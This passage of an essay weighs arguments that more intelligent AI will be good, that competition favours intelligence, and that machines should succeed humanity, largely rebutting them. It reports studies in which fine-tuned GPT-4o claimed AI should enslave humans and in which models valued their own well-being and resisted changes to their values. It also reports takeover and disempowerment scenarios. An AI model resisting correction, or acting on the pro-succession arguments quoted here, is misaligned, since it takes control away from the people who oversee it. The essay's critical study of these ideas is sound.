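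If that is right, intelligence makes people better at defending whatever side they are already on, which is a problem for the better-values argument. The result became famous, but it has not held up well. *Reasons and the “Motivated Numeracy Effect”* (Ballarini and Sloman, 2017) found that politics biased people's answers, but did not find that it biased numerate people more. Kahan replied, in correspondence published in *Dan Kahan tells this story* (Gelman, 2018), that this study was not a real replication. It differed from his in the number of participants and in how widely they varied in numeracy and ideology.

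The complaint was reasonable, and Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) designed their study, *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, to meet it. They recruited 2,355 people, about twice as many as in the original study, from a panel that represents the US population. One of the original researchers had agreed beforehand that the panel was representative enough. They also added health care, illegal immigration, police accountability and taxes to the original topic of gun control.

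Their participants were biased too. They were about 9 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly when the right answer suited their politics. But the same increase in numeracy raised the chance of a correct answer by almost the same amount whether the answer was welcome (11.1 points) or unwelcome (11.0 points). On gun control, the original topic, the less numerate half showed clear bias and the more numerate half showed hardly any, though the difference between the halves could have been chance. Stagnaro and colleagues list ten earlier replication attempts by other teams, of which one, in Australia, succeeded, six failed and three had mixed results.

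A later experiment on climate change gives weaker evidence for the same conclusion. *Motivated reasoning about climate change and the influence of Numeracy* found that more numerate people were better at telling the results of two invented studies apart, but it was unclear whether they also favoured their own side less.

The best evidence therefore suggests that people who are better with numbers get more facts right, even unwelcome ones. This modestly supports the premise that intelligent minds find more truths. But across the five topics in the large study, the 9-point bias was no smaller among people who were better with numbers, and someone who reads a table correctly may still act badly on it.

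### Rising test scores and falling violence

The psychologist Steven Pinker makes a much bolder case from history. Average IQ test performance has risen in many countries since about the First World War, a trend known as the Flynn effect. Big Think, summarising Pinker's book *The Better Angels of Our Nature*, puts the gain at three points a decade. By today's norms, an average person from 1910 would score about 70. Violence has fallen over a much longer period. *Taming the devil within us* (Pinker, 2011) estimates that Europe's annual homicide rate fell from about 40 per 100,000 people in the fourteenth century to 1.3 at the end of the twentieth.

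Pinker connects intelligence and good conduct through abstract reasoning, the ability that has improved most. To apply the golden rule, people have to imagine themselves on the receiving end of their own actions, and this may be easier for someone used to thinking about hypothetical cases. He calls the possible result a "moral Flynn effect" but says only that "the idea is not crazy". In *Are We Becoming Morally Smarter?*, published in the magazine *Reason*, the science writer Michael Shermer goes further and argues that better abstract reasoning has improved moral reasoning.

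Flynn was more cautious about what the scores mean. Econlib reports his view that people have become better at puzzles and at seeing similarities but not at arithmetic, and are better described as "more modern" than as smarter. But he suspected that modern people find it easier to think about moral hypotheticals, which is the part of his view that best supports Pinker.

The timing fits badly, though. Most of the fall in European homicide happened before 1900, before IQ tests existed, and Pinker himself credits much of it to stronger states and trade. After test scores started rising, the world fought its two deadliest wars, and the American homicide rate roughly doubled between 1960 and 1980. A defender can point out that attitudes to women, racial minorities and gay people have improved greatly since then, and that these changes more plausibly came from taking someone else's point of view.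 But schooling, wealth and television spread over the same decades, and with only one history to examine, nobody can separate their effects from those of abstract reasoning.

In *Pinker the Prophet* (Jervis, 2011), political scientist Robert Jervis objects to how Pinker contrasts reason with religion, and says that religion deserves credit for its part in many antiwar and human-rights movements. IdeaFestival's *Our broad, sober, rational, far-reaching sympathies* quotes the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, who finds Pinker's book "self-congratulatory" about educated Western liberals. The complaint is partly about tone, but it also raises a real difficulty, because people who measure moral progress by how far others have come to agree with them will tend to find that people like themselves are the most advanced.

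Schwitzgebel has also studied whether skill at moral reasoning changes conduct. He and Joshua Rust surveyed American professors and found that ethicists condemned eating meat much more often than professors outside philosophy, but were not clearly less likely to have eaten it at their last evening meal. Ethicists have plenty of practice at the kind of reasoning that a superintelligence would supposedly excel at, though they are not necessarily more intelligent than their colleagues.

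All these studies compare people with other people. Nearly everyone, whatever their test score, feels some sympathy, fears disgrace and needs other people's help. If intelligence makes people behave better, it may do so by helping them act on feelings they already have, which a machine might lack. The studies also cover a narrow range of ability. If one group of Warwick students cooperates more than another, that is weak evidence of how a mind as far above both groups as they are above mice would behave.

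### What AI models prefer

AI models differ from one another much more than students do, and some of the evidence about them favours the optimists. In *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, Myers and Everett cite studies from 2025 and 2026 in which more capable current AI systems tend to match human moral intuitions more closely. For one of these studies, Zaim bin Ahmad and Takemoto gave 52 language models dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. Among the models that anyone could download, larger ones came closer to the choices people make. But newer versions of a model didn't always come closer than the ones they replaced.

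Myers and Everett attribute most of this pattern to the work of developers, who reward their models for answers people approve of and test them for bad behaviour before release. Myers and Everett say an equally capable model without such training, or one retrained to remove its effects, doesn't show the same agreement with human values. To separate the effects of capability and training, researchers would have to give models of very different ability exactly the same training in conduct, or none.

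Another problem is that moral dilemmas test knowledge of people. More capable models should be better at predicting which answers people will approve of, regardless of how they would act if nobody were checking.

Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tried to find out what models prefer by having each one choose between two outcomes, such as receiving a sum of money or saving a number of lives. From many such choices they worked out how strongly the model favoured each outcome, much as a chess federation calculates ratings from game results.

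Mazeika and colleagues first checked for circular preferences, like those of the agent who keeps paying a trader to swap the same fruit. A model that chose at random between each pair of three outcomes would produce a circle a quarter of the time, because two of the eight possible sets of choices are circular. In the largest models, they found circles less than 1% of the time. More capable models had more coherent preferences, as someone who expects intelligence to remove contradictions would predict.

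The preferences themselves were less reassuring. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, made choices implying that it would give up about ten American lives to save one Japanese life, and that it valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. As far as anyone knows, OpenAI's engineers intended neither. More capable models also objected more to future changes in their values, a tendency Bostrom predicted for agents with almost any goal.

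Another finding seems more favourable to the better-values argument. The preferences of different models became more alike as the models became more capable, as they would if intelligence led every mind towards the same moral truth. But the models had also learned from much of the same text, so their preferences might have converged for that reason instead. The models also valued lives differently according to nationality, which would be surprising if they were approaching a moral truth.

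One weakness of the method is that a model must pick one of two groups to save. It can't answer that all lives matter equally, and small leanings can add up to a striking exchange rate. Mazeika and colleagues asked each question in both orders to cancel any habit of picking the first option, which helps with part of the problem. A model's answer to a hypothetical question may also be a poor guide to what it would do with real power. The results show that coherence can grow with capability without making preferences fair, but they don't show that capability made the preferences unfair.

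### Changing a model's conduct

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues tested more directly whether a model can be capable but behave badly. They further trained GPT-4o, which normally behaves well, on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with a program and gets code with a hidden security flaw. The examples contained no opinions and no mention of harming people.

Betley and colleagues then asked the model questions unrelated to programming. On a set of eight, it gave a badly misaligned answer about 20% of the time, while the original model almost never did. Its answers included the claim that AI should enslave humans, dangerous suggestions for a bored user, and Nazi leaders as good dinner guests. The researchers excluded incoherent answers, so the figure isn't simply the result of a broken model.

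In a second experiment, the researchers trained another copy on the same flawed code, but this time the user said he needed it for a class on computer security. That copy hardly misbehaved. Both copies learned to write flawed code, so that can't have been enough to corrupt the model. The first copy seems to have misbehaved because it learned to deceive someone who trusted it.

This result is a problem for the view that intelligence brings good values. Training on a single narrow task is tiny compared with the training that gave GPT-4o its abilities, and the model could still discuss ethics afterwards. Yet its general intelligence didn't stop its conduct from turning bad. A superintelligence might resist such retraining, but it would then protect whatever values it already had, good or bad.

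The experiment also has a more hopeful interpretation. The misbehaviour spread because the model had apparently learned from human writing that deceiving a customer, praising tyrants and giving reckless advice go together. Different kinds of good conduct may be linked in the same way, so training a model to be honest in a few settings could make it more decent in others. That would make good values easier to instil than people once feared, but someone would still have to instil them.

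Even a company that tries to align its models can fail. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after the model fell short in internal alignment tests.

None of these studies can isolate the effect of intelligence. Every model in them learned from human writing, which is full of moral judgements, and nearly all had further training to be helpful and harmless. Capable models may behave well because they have absorbed more of what people think and responded better to their training, and they may also have learned any bad behaviour from people. Isolating the effect of intelligence would require a highly capable machine that had learned nothing from people and had not been trained to behave well, and building one just for this test would be unwise.

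### Why the idea seems natural

Most people who hear that AI is becoming more intelligent won't have read this evidence. Myers and Everett ran nine experiments on what such people assume, with 3,895 mostly British participants in total. They published their hypotheses and methods in advance, so they couldn't pick whichever analysis gave the most striking result.

In several of the experiments, participants read about either a man called Tom or an AI called OmegaAI. Both began with very low intelligence and became superhumanly intelligent after a breakthrough, which was a pill for Tom and an advance in machine learning for OmegaAI. The story included no change in character. Participants rated Tom or OmegaAI before and after the breakthrough on scales from 1 to 7.

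They might have had a broad idea of intelligence that included wisdom. One experiment with 362 people therefore told them to think only of how well Tom or OmegaAI could achieve "whatever goal" he or it was working towards, which is close to Bostrom's definition. It also asked separately about moral competence, such as knowing which acts people consider wrong, and moral motivation, such as wanting to help others and avoid harm. The estimated changes in the ratings were:

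| | Tom | OmegaAI |
|---|---|---|
| Moral competence | +2.4 | +2.5 |
| Moral motivation | +0.8 | +1.8 |
| Trustworthiness | +0.2 | +2.0 |
| Danger | +0.5 | −0.4 |

Participants expected a more intelligent machine to know more about morality, which is sensible, but also to care more about it. They linked intelligence to caring more strongly in a machine than in a person. If anything, one would expect the link to be stronger in people, since they depend on one another's goodwill and a machine may not. Myers and Everett suggest that people think of human decency as a matter of feeling, which even an unintelligent person can have, but suppose that a machine would have to work out how to be decent by reasoning.

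The starting point exaggerates the effect a little, because almost anything would be an improvement on a machine not intelligent enough to understand what it was doing. But in two of the earlier experiments, the AI started out comparable to existing models, and participants still rated it as more moral after its intelligence increased.

People were less consistent about danger. In the experiment above, participants thought the cleverer AI slightly less dangerous, but in another, with 365 people, they expected greater intelligence to make an AI both more trustworthy and more dangerous. Those two expectations are compatible, because a trustworthy surgeon can do more damage than a trustworthy clerk. All the participants were reacting to short invented stories, though, and might behave differently towards an AI they had to rely on.

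Opinions can't show whether intelligent machines will be good, but these experiments may help explain why people readily believe they will be. Myers and Everett accept that the public's assumption is roughly correct about today's AI models, because companies have trained the capable ones to behave well. They worry that people who credit the good behaviour to intelligence will see less need for that training, and that companies will then do less of it.

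## The argument that evolution and physics favour intelligence

People who make the selection argument trust the process that produces intelligent minds, in which organisms, companies and machines compete and the better adapted ones spread. They think one badly behaved AI model matters little, because something better will replace it.

Verdon set out the argument in 2022 in his *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, a list of points explaining effective accelerationism. Its main steps are:

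1. Matter tends to rearrange itself so that it captures more free energy, which is energy that can do work, and turns it into entropy, roughly disorder. The universe "exponentially favors" futures in which this has happened.
2. Life is one result, because organisms that copy themselves use up energy faster. Intelligence is another, because it helps organisms find resources.
3. States and companies are like larger organisms that compete for resources. Capitalism directs resources to the useful ones, so it is itself a form of intelligence.
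4. Variety helps this process adapt, and central control reduces variety.
5. People should therefore have "faith" in the process, speed it up and follow the "will of the universe".

### What England's physics shows

Verdon credits the physics to Jeremy England, who was then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). England works with fluctuation theorems, which relate the heat that a process gives off to how hard the process is to reverse. For a system whose surroundings stay at one temperature, the simplest version is

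P(forward) / P(reverse) = e^(Q/kT)

where Q is the heat given off, T is the temperature and k is a physical constant. If a change gives off heat equal to 10 times kT, it is about 22,000 times as likely as its exact reverse.

England (2012), in *Statistical Physics of Self-Replication*, applied this idea to a dividing bacterium. Two bacteria almost never turn back into one bacterium and the food that made the other. Division must therefore give off heat, and England derived the minimum amount. For a simple replicator, meaning anything that copies itself, the result is

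s ≥ ln(g/δ)

where s is the entropy produced in making one copy, g is the rate at which each individual copies itself, and δ is the rate at which a copy falls back into the ingredients it came from. Fast copying and long life both raise the minimum.

One of England's examples is an RNA molecule that copies itself in an hour and has a half-life of four years. Copying it must release at least 7 kilocalories of heat per mole, and the real reaction releases about 10. DNA lasts millions of times longer, so a DNA molecule that copied itself as fast would have to release at least 16, which is more than the reaction can supply. England thought this might help explain why RNA seems to have come before DNA in the origin of life.

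These figures are the minimum heat that copying can give off. They don't imply that things which give off more heat are more likely to exist. Verdon calls it "more optimal" to turn energy into entropy faster, but England was impressed by how little the gut bacterium *E. coli* wasted. In his draft, he estimated that it gives off less than three times the minimum heat, and MIT News' *How quickly can a bacterium grow* gives the published paper's figure as about six times at most.

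The formula also compares a change only with its own reverse, not with everything else that might happen. A sheet of paper would give off heat by burning, yet it can lie in a drawer for centuries. If physics favoured whatever gives off heat fastest, it would favour fires over brains. A kilogram of dry wood that burns for an hour gives off roughly 4,000 watts, whereas a human brain, which weighs more, uses about 20. Verdon could answer that brains find fuel that no fire could reach, such as uranium. That is true, but fluctuation theorems don't predict that brains will appear or that they will keep wanting more fuel.

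Even the link between heat and success at copying may be weaker than England thought. Kolchinsky (2024), in *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates*, points out that δ is the rate at which replicators turn back into the ingredients they were made from, not the rate at which they die. A dead bacterium turns into waste rather than back into sugar and oxygen, and the two processes have separate rates. About one *E. coli* in 2,000 dies per generation. Using that death rate for δ gives a minimum of 7.6, whereas a dividing bacterium produces about 3.3 × 10¹¹ in the same units. The minimum is tens of billions of times below the real figure, so it doesn't help predict how fast bacteria grow.

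Kolchinsky also proves that nothing can both copy itself and break back down into its ingredients at fixed rates per individual. A molecule that helps its ingredients turn into copies must help the reverse reaction just as much. Copies would then break down mostly with the help of other copies, so each would break down faster the more copies there were.

The term Verdon uses, "dissipative adaptation", belongs to a different part of England's work. *Statistical Physics of Adaptation* (2014), by England and colleagues, deals with large numbers of particles under an outside force that keeps changing, and it doesn't assume that anything copies itself. Particles that absorb energy from the force can use it to jump into a new arrangement. Once they have given off that energy as heat, they can't easily jump back. Over time, the particles may come to look well adapted to the force.

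This could be an important idea about how life began, but not every system behaves this way. Sand on a vibrating metal plate collects along the lines where the plate stays still, so it ends up absorbing less energy. The mechanism also doesn't require particles to learn or predict anything. Verdon needs a further step from matter that absorbs energy to minds that look for it, and he asserts that step in his notes without arguing for it.

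### Fisher's theorem

Verdon bases his case for variety on the fundamental theorem of natural selection, which the biologist R. A. Fisher published in 1930. In Verdon's version, the average fitness of a population changes at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness. He concludes that regulation slows progress by making companies and technologies more alike.

Fitness here means the number of descendants an organism leaves. Suppose half the bacteria in a dish leave one descendant each and the other half leave three. The average is 2 and the variance is 1. In the next generation, three-quarters of the bacteria are of the type that leaves three, so the average is 2.5. It has risen by 0.5, which is the first generation's variance divided by its average. A generation later it rises by only 0.3, because the bacteria vary less.

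The full theorem is narrower than Verdon's version. It covers only the variation that offspring reliably inherit, and only the change that natural selection would cause if the environment and the effects of each gene stayed the same, which they seldom do. For example, once the faster bacteria have filled the dish, food runs short and each leaves about one descendant, so average fitness is lower than when the experiment started.

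Leaving more descendants isn't the same as living better. A tree that grows taller than its neighbours gets more light and spreads more seed, so its neighbours' descendants grow taller too. In the end every tree spends much of its energy on a trunk, and the forest gets no more sunlight than before. When male lions take over a group of females, they often kill the cubs so that the mothers will mate again sooner. Selection favours this because it gives the killers more offspring.

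Verdon is right that people learn from trying different things, and officials who allow only one design for a reactor or a drug trial may never find a better one. But selection improves a population because some members survive while many others fail. Start-ups can run many experiments because one bankruptcy doesn't ruin the rest. If an experiment killed everyone, nobody would be left to copy the more careful competitors.

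### What markets select for

Verdon's case against central control is better supported than his physics. He argues that officials see only part of what is happening, information gets distorted on its way up to them, their models are too simple for a chaotic system, and corruption at the top spreads to everything below. The economist Friedrich Hayek made a similar case in 1945. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and manufacturers all over the world use less of it without needing to know why.

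A system that does this is intelligent in roughly Legg and Hutter's sense, since it achieves something in many different circumstances, but it still matters what it achieves. Markets respond to what people will pay for, so they respond more to people with more money and hardly at all to harms to people other than the buyer and seller.

Leaded petrol is evidence against the view that markets favour intelligence. Oil companies sold it from the 1920s because lead was a cheap way to stop engines knocking. The exhaust damaged children's brains and lowered their test scores. Competition didn't end this, because drivers who paid more for unleaded fuel would mostly have protected other people's children. Governments eventually banned leaded petrol, using the kind of top-down control that Verdon distrusts.

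### The "will of the universe"

Even if Verdon is right about all of this and the universe does favour larger and more intelligent civilisations, it doesn't follow that people should help bring them about. David Hume observed that writers on morality often move from statements about what is to statements about what ought to be without explaining the step. Verdon's argument needs a further premise, that what tends to happen is good, before it can support a conclusion about what people should do.

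A reader objected in a comment on Verdon's notes with the example of a doctor who could treat your mother's cancer but declines. He says it is the will of the universe that she die and that the nitrogen and phosphorus in her body nourish younger living things. He may be right about the nitrogen, but that gives him no reason to let her die.

Following the will of the universe is also poor guidance because nobody can disobey it. If regulators succeeded in stopping AI, the laws of physics would have permitted that outcome as they permit everything else that happens, and Verdon would have to say that the universe had favoured the regulators. If following the universe's will means increasing entropy, the long-term goal is presumably a state in which no free energy remains and nothing can live.

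Verdon could reply that he simply values intelligence, and uses physics only to work out which way of increasing it will succeed. Some of his wording suggests this, as when he says that staying attached to the human form is counterproductive "if one seeks to increase the amount of intelligence in the universe". That position is coherent, but it amounts to the successor argument, and thermodynamics gives no reason to share his goal.

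### Nick Land's race

Verdon notes that Nick Land, a British philosopher who taught at the University of Warwick in the 1990s, had already treated capitalism as a form of intelligence. Land denies that there is any other goal for people to weigh against the growth of intelligence, and he doesn't promise that the outcome will be pleasant for them.

Pollack's *Of Machines and Monkeys* reproduces part of a blog post in which Land attacks the orthogonality thesis. Land starts from Omohundro's basic drives, such as self-preservation and gathering resources, which most writers treat as means. Land claims that these drives "exhaust the domain of real purposes", because "Nature has never generated a terminal value except through hypertrophy of an instrumental value." On this view, every final goal that nature has produced is an overgrown means to something else. People love their children, for example,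 because ancestors who did so left more descendants.

Pollack finds that account of where values come from plausible. But he objects that if there is no purpose outside nature, he is free to choose any goal, including the health and happiness of human societies. Land dismisses such concerns as "monkey business", but Pollack sides with humans.

Land's account of where values come from also counts against his conclusion. If a means can become a final goal, then there are final goals other than the basic drives. Parents who adopt a child love the child even though this doesn't spread their genes. Evolution explains why they can do this, but they aren't secretly pursuing some other goal.

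According to Triple Ampersand's *Rational Inhumanism Vs Landian Anti-Philosophy* (2025), Land also argues from competition that any intelligence that improves itself will out-compete any that does not. Minds that pursue other goals would therefore disappear, and self-improvement would be the only goal to last. Richard Sutton likewise expects power to pass to the most intelligent.

In a long enough competition, even a mild interest in something other than self-improvement is a serious handicap. Suppose two machines start out equal. One puts all its resources into improving itself and grows by 10% a year, while the other also makes paintings and grows by 9%. After a century, the first is about two and a half times as powerful as the other, and after a thousand years it is about 9,000 times as powerful.

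But a patient machine that wants paintings could put them off and put all its resources into self-improvement, so it would grow as fast as a machine that only wants to improve itself. Competition would then remove impatience rather than the wish to paint. This may be little comfort, because if the race never ended, the machine would never paint, and nobody watching could tell the two machines apart.

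Another of Land's arguments doesn't depend on intelligence winning. In a post called *Will-to-Think*, he imagines offering Gandhi a pill that would make him far more intelligent but might change his values in ways he couldn't foresee. Land thinks Gandhi must either take it or admit that he trusts something more than intelligence to tell him what is right, and he considers the second option self-defeating. Yet Gandhi could refuse this pill and still trust careful thought. He could look for a safer pill, or first spend some years working out which changes to his values would be improvements.

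### Whether competition can be stopped

The psychiatrist Scott Alexander takes Land's picture of competition seriously in *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), an essay about situations in which competition leaves everyone worse off. He imagines a lake with a thousand fish farms, each of which would earn $1,000 a month. But waste from each farm costs every farm $1 a month, so none of them makes any money. Then someone invents a waste filter that costs $300 a month to run. All the farmers install it, and each earns $700 a month.

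One farmer now switches off his filter. He saves $300 and loses a dollar to his own waste, so he earns $999, while everyone else earns $699. Any farmer who copies him also gains $299. If each does what pays best, all the filters go off and profits return to zero. Cleverer farmers would reach that point sooner unless they also found a way to make one another keep the filters on. A fine of $300 a month for switching off a filter would be enough, because a farmer who switched his off would then earn $699, a dollar less than if he had left it on.

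Alexander thinks competition hasn't yet destroyed everything people value partly because there have been spare resources and physical limits, and because companies and governments have had to please human beings. Technology could weaken all of these. The other restraint is coordination, such as the fine, and countries sometimes manage it. In 1987 they agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, even though each could have gained by letting the others go first.

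A follower of Land would say that those who restrain themselves eventually lose to those who don't. That is true when some rivals haven't agreed to restrain themselves. But if everyone agrees and can enforce the agreement, no unrestrained competitor is left to win. Alexander doubts that people can maintain such an agreement forever by themselves. He hopes for a superintelligence strong enough to end the worst kinds of competition, but he expects it to help only if someone first gives it human values.

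### Winning and being right

Triple Ampersand's essay, apparently by the philosopher Reza Negarestani, attacks Land's reasoning more directly. It accepts for the sake of argument that self-improving minds will out-compete others, but denies that this would justify anything, because which minds survive is a separate question from which deserve to. The essay makes the same objection to treating markets as judges. It calls a price "a signal, not a reason", because a price records what happened under a particular distribution of power and scarcity.

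Land also argues that if everything we want "leads through Pythia" (his name for a superintelligence, taken from the oracle at Delphi), "then what we really want is Pythia." The essay replies that needing something as a means doesn't make it the goal. A writer needs oxygen to write, for example, but doesn't want oxygen instead of writing.

The essay then offers a different idea of intelligence, in which a rational being makes claims, gives reasons for them, listens to objections and changes its mind when it turns out to be wrong. Predators may have helped to make animals clever, but winning a fight doesn't show that a claim is true. On this account, a machine that people could obey or admire but never question would be a ruler rather than an intelligence. Land's defenders sometimes say that "only time will tell" who is right, but the essay points out that they are themselves giving a reason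 when they say this.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that victory would show the machines to be right, but it offers less protection against the machines themselves. A system that never gave reasons could still run factories and armies better than people do, and refusing to call it intelligent wouldn't slow it down. The essay's practical proposal is to build institutions where people can challenge and correct powerful systems, but those institutions would also have to survive the competition.

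### Competing consciousness away

One bad outcome of selection could be a world full of intelligence in which nobody feels anything. Verdon writes in his notes that there is no need to worry about "zombie" forms of higher intelligence, because they would be at a disadvantage against conscious ones. He supposes that consciousness appears naturally once intelligence passes a certain threshold.

In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Nick Bostrom describes a possible future in which people can copy minds into computers and take them apart. A mind that is slow at arithmetic can hire a separate module to do it. As modules become standardised, hiring them gets cheaper than keeping one's own abilities, and minds that outsource more do better. Eventually the economy might consist only of modules trading with one another. Such a society could have extraordinary technology, but no whole mind would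 be left to be conscious or enjoy it.

In another of Bostrom's scenarios, the survivors may be conscious but do nothing except work. Humour, music and play take time and energy. One theory is that they evolved partly because they are hard to fake, so they show a possible mate or ally that someone is healthy and clever. If machines could inspect each other's abilities directly, they would not need humour, music or play for this purpose.

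Verdon can point out that evolution produced conscious animals, which suggests that consciousness is useful or accompanies something useful. But evolution had only nerve cells to work with, and the most efficient design in silicon may be quite different. Companies choose AI models for their abilities and cost, so if an unconscious model wrote proofs as well as a conscious one at half the price, buyers would have no commercial reason to prefer the conscious one. Nobody has a settled theory of consciousness, so Verdon's assurance is a guess, and so are Bostrom's scenarios, which he offers as possibilities rather than forecasts.

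Bostrom thinks people could reliably prevent such outcomes only through a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making body at the top. A singleton might be a democratic world government or a superintelligent machine, and it could tax or forbid ways of competing that destroy what people value. That is very close to the central control Verdon wants to avoid, and it could go badly for the reasons he gives.

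### Institutions that stop needing people

Selection could also go wrong without eliminating anybody's consciousness. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that people could lose control of their future even if no AI tried to seize it. They say that companies, governments and cultures serve people reasonably well partly because these institutions depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers.

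When an AI can do one of these jobs better and more cheaply, somebody has a good reason to use it. A company that refuses may lose to competitors that use it, and a country that keeps its human officers may fall behind its rivals. Even if no single decision is foolish or malicious, institutions gradually have less reason to act on what people want.

Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year, of which 60 are wages. AI then raises output to 1,000 while wages stay at 60. Workers are no poorer, but their share has fallen from 60% to 6%. If the government taxes all income at the same rate, workers' share of its revenue falls just as far, and losing their taxes would barely affect its budget. A general strike that would once have stopped the country would now stop very little of it.

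Kulveit and colleagues add that the problem can spread from one institution to another. People whose wages are shrinking would normally turn to the government, but companies that run on AI could use their profits to influence it, and AI systems could increasingly write the news that voters read.

The obvious objection is that societies already look after many people they don't need, such as pensioners, who receive a large share of public spending in rich countries. But pensioners vote, and younger voters have parents and expect to grow old themselves. Countries that live off oil may be a better comparison. Some of their rulers can pay an army without taxing anyone much, and many of them have given their citizens little say in government. Norway is an exception, but it was already a stable democracy when it found oil.

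### The record of markets

Verdon's best evidence is what competition has done so far. Two centuries ago, most people lived in extreme poverty, and now about one in ten do. Nobody planned this in detail. Companies that found cheaper ways to make cloth or grow wheat made money, others copied them, and prices fell. Where governments tried to plan everything, people usually did worse. North and South Korea had similar people and customs when they separated, but the South became many times richer.

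This record is good evidence against running an AI industry like the North Korean economy. It is weaker evidence that competition needs no guidance, because the successful economies also had courts, safety laws, public schools and bans on products such as leaded petrol. South Korea's government also directed cheap credit to the industries it wanted to grow.

The record also comes entirely from a time when production needed people, so employers had to raise wages to attract workers as output grew. The number of American horses and mules, by contrast, fell from more than 20 million in 1915 to about 3 million in 1960. The economy grew enormously over that period, but tractors and lorries did the animals' work more cheaply, so their owners stopped breeding them.

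Unlike horses, people can own shares in the machines that replace them, and they can vote. That might be enough to make almost everyone rich. But a share is worth something only while courts enforce the owner's claim to it. Kulveit and colleagues worry that courts and governments may have less reason to enforce such claims once they no longer need human taxpayers and soldiers.

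## The argument that more intelligent machines should succeed us

People who make the successor argument think it could be a triumph if machines took the future away from humanity, though most people would call it a disaster. Supporters care more about intelligence itself, or about what a greater intelligence could feel and create, than about the species that now has most of it. Moravec compared the machines to children who inherit the world, and later writers have tried to explain why people should welcome them.

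### Sutton's prediction

Richard Sutton, who won the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, gave a short version of the argument in September 2025. In Patel's *Richard Sutton*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he set out four steps:

1. No government or organisation speaks for all of humanity, and people don't agree on how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
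3. They won't stop at the human level, so they will reach superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

Sutton overstated his case when he called all four steps sure to happen and concluded that succession is inevitable. Scientists cloned a sheep in 1996, but as far as anyone knows nobody has cloned a person, even though there is no world government to prevent it. People can agree not to do one thing without agreeing on how to run the world, though restraint will be harder with AI because it is far more profitable than human cloning.

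The step from intelligence to power also needs a qualification, because the most powerful people are seldom the most intelligent. Elections, inheritance and luck matter too. Sutton could answer that people differ little in intelligence, and that humans dominate chimpanzees because the gap between the two species is much larger. He would probably be right that a large enough gap brings power, provided that the machines want it or somebody gives it to them.

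His conclusion is broad, since he counts succession by "augmented humans" as well as by AI. A world where people have improved their memories and a world with no people would both fulfil the prediction.

The four steps don't imply that succession would be good, and Sutton acknowledges that it could turn out well or badly. In OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, an essay adapted from a Harvard lecture, Dean Ball makes much the same forecast but dislikes it. He expects that companies running without human labour could outcompete the rest, until people no longer direct the economy. He thinks many in the AI industry silently accept this future.

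### Why Sutton approves

Sutton adds other premises to argue that people should approve of this succession. He asks them to step back from being human and take "the point of view of the universe". From there he sees a history in four great stages, in which dust formed stars, stars made planets, planets gave rise to life, and life is now giving rise to designed minds. Parents can make an intelligent child without understanding how intelligence works, but Sutton thinks engineers who design a mind will understand it, so they and their machines will be able to change it much faster. He says people should be proud of starting the transition to designed minds.

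But a later stage need not be better. In about five billion years the Sun will swell and probably burn up the Earth, which few people would call progress. The universe also has no point of view, though the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick used the phrase "the point of view of the universe" to express the idea that one person's good matters no more than another's. On that reading, taking this point of view means counting the good of everyone who can feel, so the deaths of eight billion people would weigh heavily against a succession that caused them.

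Sutton's contrast between design and replication also fits poorly with his own research. He told Patel that the best way to build AI is to let it try things and learn from what happens, with nobody telling it what to do. Engineers would design the learning method, but they might not understand the resulting mind much better than parents understand their child's.

Sutton also suggests that people could regard AIs as their offspring and celebrate what they achieve. He says this is a choice, and people could equally decide that the machines are "not us" and be horrified. He finds it odd that something people feel so strongly about could be a choice. But if regarding AIs as offspring is a choice, it can't be a reason to welcome them, because people could make the same choice about any successor, however cruel or stupid.

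Patel objected that even real kinship doesn't make a successor good. The Nazis were human, he said, and anyone who expected the next generation to be Nazis would worry about handing power to them. Sutton replied that most people have never had much influence over governments or nuclear weapons anyway. He added that the world is "pretty bad" and humanity's record is not very good, so he is open to change. Patel answered that a Russian in the 1900s might well have wanted change, but would have been wise to ask what kind before supporting the Bolshevik Revolution.

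Patel's argument is the stronger one in this exchange. A poor record is a reason to replace humanity only if the replacement is likely to do better, and Sutton gave no evidence that it would.

Sutton then agreed that people should try to make the future good, but warned them against feeling entitled to it because they were here first. He thinks it "kind of aggressive" to insist that the future go one way, since people who want different futures will come into conflict. He would rather people focused on their own lives and families. This is decent advice for most people, but a company that builds a superintelligence to take over from humanity is also imposing one future on everyone else.

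Patel proposed treating AI as sensible parents treat their children, teaching it to be honest and to refuse to do harm but not planning its career. Sutton asked whether there are any values that everyone can agree on. Patel thought not, but said that this doesn't stop people from giving their children a good education. Sutton accepted the comparison, agreeing that people should try to pass on good principles, and added that change should be voluntary rather than imposed. This position is very different from trusting whatever is most intelligent.

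Earlier in the interview, Sutton imagined a digital mind that sends out copies of itself and later absorbs what they have learned. He warned that the new material could contain viruses or hidden goals that would take over the mind and destroy it. Sutton thinks a successor will need to guard against hidden goals, and people who want to know a successor's goals before giving it power are taking the same precaution.

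In a press essay excerpted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, Sutton asked whether parents would want a button that turned off a child who did the wrong thing. No decent parent would, but children usually have some capacity for sympathy, and a cruel child grows up to have roughly the strength of one person. When asked whether he would be at peace with AIs wiping out humanity, Sutton said he didn't think there was "anything sacred about human DNA". But few people who fear extinction are worried about the DNA.

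### Faggella's worthy successor

Daniel Faggella, who runs an AI market research firm, thinks that only some machines would deserve to take over. He wants the goal of advanced AI to be a "worthy successor". A report reproduced by the Center for Genetics and Society describes this as an intelligence so powerful and wise that people would "gladly prefer" to let it, rather than humanity, decide what course life takes next.

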